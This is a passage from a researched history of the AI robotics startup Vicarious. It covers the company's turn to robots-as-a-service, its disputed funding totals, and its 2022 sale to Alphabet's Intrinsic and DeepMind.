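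Phoenix compared ordinary industrial robots to the computers of 1965, which took a firm of engineers a year to build and did only one thing. In PYMNTS's *Vicarious*, an interview from the Covid-19 pandemic, he called his alternative "Robots-as-a-Service", under which an online retailer could hire extra robots for the holiday season and return them afterwards. He thought the pandemic had increased demand, because people were buying more online and warehouses wanted their workers further apart.

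The most detailed example is Vicarious' *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020), a case study of Pitney Bowes. Pitney Bowes had trouble finding enough temporary workers to fill subscription boxes for a client, and its managers didn't want to spend a large sum on robots after seeing other automation projects disappoint. The robots had to handle about 15 new products and 200 different combinations of items each month. Vicarious reported that the cost per unit fell by about 35% within a few months. The case study was marketing material and doesn't explain how the saving was measured. But Gregg Zegras, who ran Pitney Bowes' e-commerce business, said on the record that Vicarious was automating work the company had been "unable to automate in the past".

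This was a real business, but it was far from the human-like learner Phoenix had described to High. The founders hadn't dropped that goal. A later version of Vicarious' home page, *Intelligent automation shouldn’t be a dream*, set out a plan to start with industrial applications, move on to general-purpose robots and end with human-level AI. It compared this to Amazon's start as a bookstore. In 2016 products were supposed to come from research on general intelligence, but the new plan put products first and made AGI the "finish line".

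### Did the investors cause the change?

Some of the timing suggests that these investors influenced Vicarious's shift toward commercial robotics. When ABB, a leading robot maker, invested in 2014, Vicarious described itself as building "software that can think and learn like a human". By the Khosla round, after also taking money from Samsung and Wipro, it was developing "general intelligence for robots". Vicarious had paying customers less than three years after Khosla Ventures gained a board seat.

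But Vicarious was interested in robots before any of these investments. George's plan in 2011 included software that acts on its surroundings, and the company was already working on motor control when ABB invested. Phoenix also said that field tests were close when he announced the Series C, so the company must have prepared for them before Khosla's $50 million could have paid for much. Investors who care about robots choose startups that are already turning to them, so the same sequence of events could have happened even if no investor had asked for robotics work.

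If Nadkarni followed his policy of taking no special rights here, that also counts against the idea that ABB steered the company. The founders described the move to robots as their own choice. George said in 2017 that the field suited their research because robots have to understand causes and deal with uncertainty, and Phoenix told PYMNTS that he had seen an opportunity because existing robots were so limited. But founders seldom announce that an investor made them change course, and neither the board minutes nor the Series C terms are public.

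The founders probably chose robotics themselves and then found investors who wanted it. Investors may have had more influence over the schedule. It is hard to raise $50 million from a venture firm while promising a product in 2031, and Phoenix's first known public promise of a product that the current round would pay for came when Khosla invested.

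## How much was raised, and the sale to Alphabet

Vicarious doesn't seem to have published a list of its rounds with amounts. The amounts recorded in press releases, news reports and databases add up to $122 million, less than half of the "over $250M" on the company's home page. Some of the difference is easy to explain, but about $100 million is not.

### The rounds that make $122 million

*Vicarious AI Funding Information*, a page on the startup recruitment site Wellfound, gives amounts for five rounds. A startup database on a Spanish government site gives the same five and a total of €111 million ($122 million at about $1.10 to the euro). The table lists these rounds alongside the investments whose size is unknown or doubtful.

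| Date | Round or investors | Amount | In the $122 million? | Source for the amount or investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First investment | $1.2 million | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal |
| Before August 2012 | Unexplained early round | $5 million | Yes | Wellfound |
| 21 August 2012 | Series A | $15 million | Yes | Good Ventures |
| March 2014 | Series B | $40 million | Yes | The Wall Street Journal |
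| April 2014 | Bezos, Yang, Friis and Benioff | Not disclosed | No | Vicarious |
| November 2014 | ABB and others | $12 million | Yes | VentureBeat |
| Spring 2015 | Samsung and Wipro | "Millions" each, under $20 million each | No | *Samsung, Wipro Follow Jeff Bezos in Funding AI Startup Vicarious* |
| 25 July 2017 | Series C | $50 million | Yes | Axios |
| By 2018 | Samsung NEXT | Not disclosed | No | Samsung NEXT |

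The $5 million may include the $1.2 million from 2010, if the databases combined everything Vicarious raised before the Series A. If the two were separate investments, the total should be $123.2 million, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

Axios also put the total at $122 million when Khosla Ventures led the Series C. It didn't name a source, but the figure is exactly the sum of the five listed rounds. Someone probably added up the public list, because the company's own total would have included the money from Bezos's group, Samsung and Wipro.

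Some databases give incomplete totals because they are missing many of the rounds. Raising.fi gives $65 million because it counts only two rounds, evidently the Series A and the Series C. Preqin's *Vicarious FPC, Inc* gives $7.2 million. It also lists Khosla Ventures as an investor and Marcello Russo as a co-founder, though Russo appears in no other account of the company.

### From $122 million to "over $250M"

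PitchBook, a financial data company, put the total at $138 million in July 2017, $16 million more than Axios. The missing investments could easily account for the difference. Samsung and Wipro together invested less than $40 million, and Wipro's share was probably only two or three million. Bezos, Yang, Friis and Benioff could have supplied some of the rest. PitchBook's breakdown isn't public, so this explanation is only plausible.

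In March 2020 Vicarious claimed to have raised "over $150M", a figure $28 million above the total of the listed rounds. Samsung, Wipro and the Bezos group could have supplied all of the difference by 2015, so the claim doesn't necessarily mean that new money came in after the Series C. Vicarious also had backers whom no announcement mentioned. Wellfound lists John Hering, the founder of the phone security company Lookout. In *Pegasus Tech Ventures*, a short profile of the Silicon Valley venture firm, May (2019) counts Vicarious among the firm's prominent holdings. Neither source gives an amount.

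The jump to $250 million is harder to explain. The home page that gives the figure is undated, and the company edited it after the sale to add a notice about the new owner. *Alphabet’s Intrinsic acquires robotic software firm Vicarious*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS published on Glamsham, used the figure on 24 April 2022. The company's stated total therefore rose by about $100 million in roughly two years. The investments missing from the $122 million can't explain this rise, because all those with known dates came before 2020 and Vicarious should already have counted them in its "over $150M".

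The figure appears in many places, but that adds little support. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) and IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* both list it with the same four investors as IANS did, and all three quote the same description of the company's technology, so they were almost certainly repeating Vicarious. The company's LinkedIn page, also edited after the sale, gives "over $200M", which is technically consistent with the $250 million on the home page. The lower figure may be an older one that nobody updated, in which case the total rose in at least two steps.

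No announced round matches the gap, but there are a few signs of later funding. The Spanish database lists two entries between the Series C and the sale, both without an amount, and one of them might be Samsung NEXT's investment. It also lists a convertible note (a loan that later turns into shares), but places it before the Series C, which is too early to explain a rise after March 2020.

A company that sells shares privately usually relies on an exemption that requires it to send the SEC a short notice, called a Form D, within 15 days. Vicarious reported its $12 million round to the SEC in 2014, but none of the databases or news reports cites a filing for anything after the Series C. This is only weak evidence that no later round took place, because *Strategic Regulatory Non Disclosure*, a study of almost 40,000 venture capital rounds, found no Form D for more than half of them.

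If Vicarious did raise another $100 million, it may not have called it a Series D. In an undated job advertisement, Vicarious described itself as "series-C funded" with several paying customers, so it was still using that label after it had begun to sell robot services. It could have sold more shares on similar terms, as it apparently did after the Series B. It could also have borrowed, since its robots-for-hire business needed a lot of equipment before it earned anything. On its home page, Vicarious called the money "funding", which startups sometimes use to include loans, but also said it came "from investors".

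The size of the staff makes a large late investment plausible. Vicarious's pension return for 2022, filed on the Department of Labor's *Form 5500 Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2023), shows 175 active participants at the start of that year, and nearly all employees could join the plan as soon as they were hired. If each cost $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only a guess, the staff would have cost $35 million a year, and the entire Series C would have lasted about 17 months. The company was presumably smaller in 2017 and had some revenue by 2020, but it's hard to see how it could have reached 2022 on $122 million.

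According to the same return, the pension plan excluded "Fathom Radiant employees". A plan would not normally need to mention another company's staff unless the two companies were connected. Built In Colorado's *Fathom Radiant* describes a firm that combines optics and electronics to build computers for training very large neural networks, with Khosla Ventures and Bezos among its investors. Perhaps Vicarious had a stake in it or shared an owner with it. Nothing public shows that any of the $250 million went to Fathom Radiant or that Fathom Radiant's fundraising counted towards the total.

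The $250 million is therefore the company's own figure. It is plausible, but outsiders can trace only about half of it to particular rounds. Even the full amount is small by 2026 standards. Prometheus, the industrial AI company that Bezos helps lead, raised $12 billion in a single round that June, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*.

### The sale and what became of the company

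The buyer was Intrinsic, which makes software that helps factories program robots without writing long custom code. According to The American Bazaar, it spent five and a half years inside X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious long-term projects, before becoming a separate Alphabet company in July 2021. It announced in April 2022 that it would buy Vicarious.

Intrinsic said that under the deal Phoenix would join it with a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff, while George and "a smaller team" would go to the research group at DeepMind. It didn't say how many people were in each group. The sale separated the first and last stages of Vicarious's plan, with Phoenix at a company that sold industrial software and George at a laboratory that was trying to build general AI.

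Intrinsic said it had agreed to acquire "the business of Vicarious". That wording suggests an asset purchase, in which the buyer takes the staff, technology and contracts but not the company itself. The old company then receives the payment, settles its debts and distributes the rest to its shareholders. Vicarious FPC, Inc. still existed in September 2023, when it filed the pension return. But a company bought outright can also keep filing as a subsidiary, so the deal's structure remains uncertain.

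Vicarious soon had few employees left. It ended its pension plan on 1 September 2022, and the number of active participants fell from 175 to 2 by the end of the year. The Department of Labor form doesn't show how many of the others moved to Intrinsic or DeepMind and how many left. Phoenix didn't stay long at Intrinsic, or at least not full time. Zonebourse's *David Phoenix* lists him as a partner at the venture capital firm Fifty Years since 2023.

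In February 2026 Intrinsic moved into Google, where it remains a distinct unit but works closely with DeepMind and uses Google's Gemini models and cloud services, as TechCrunch reported in *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google*. It had previously belonged to Other Bets, Alphabet's group of long-term projects outside Google's main business. TechCentral.ie's *Alphabet buys back robotics company Intrinsic* (2026) describes Intrinsic's work with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn on factories whose robots adapt when production changes. Vicarious had sold much the same idea to makers of cosmetics and subscription boxes.

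In September 2026, Intrinsic made its basic robotics infrastructure open source, according to *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots* (Wheatley, 2026). How much of Vicarious's software remains in Intrinsic's products doesn't seem to be public.

### Why the backers' returns are unknown

Neither side announced the price, and no reliable report of it seems to exist. Alphabet is so large that it could probably have spent several hundred million dollars without having to disclose the amount separately, so its silence is poor evidence of a low price.

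Preqin lists a "current valuation" of about $408 million for Vicarious but gives no source or date for the figure. Its profile also describes the company as if it were still independent and planning to expand in Europe. Even a correct valuation from an earlier funding round would not show what Intrinsic paid.

The price alone wouldn't be enough to work out anyone's gain or loss. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back from a sale before founders and staff receive anything for their ordinary shares. Suppose, for illustration, that investors had put $250 million into preferred shares and that $100 million was left for shareholders after the company paid its debts. If all the preferred shares ranked equally, each backer would recover 40 cents on the dollar. If the investors who supplied the last $100 million had negotiated the right to be paid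 first, they would recover all their money, and the earlier investors, including Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures, would get nothing.

If the sale price is high enough, investors do better by converting their preferred shares into ordinary ones and taking a percentage of the proceeds. Each investor's return then depends on the price they paid per share. In a $500 million sale, an investor who bought in when the company was worth $50 million would make up to ten times their money, depending on how much later share issues had diluted their stake, while one who bought in at $500 million would only break even. No reliable valuation from any of Vicarious's rounds seems to be public.

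A buyer of a research team may also reserve part of the price for staff who agree to stay, and outside shareholders get none of that money. DCVC, one of the few backers to mention the outcome, lists Vicarious as an "exit", the industry's term for leaving an investment at a profit or a loss. It doesn't disclose the sale price or its own return.
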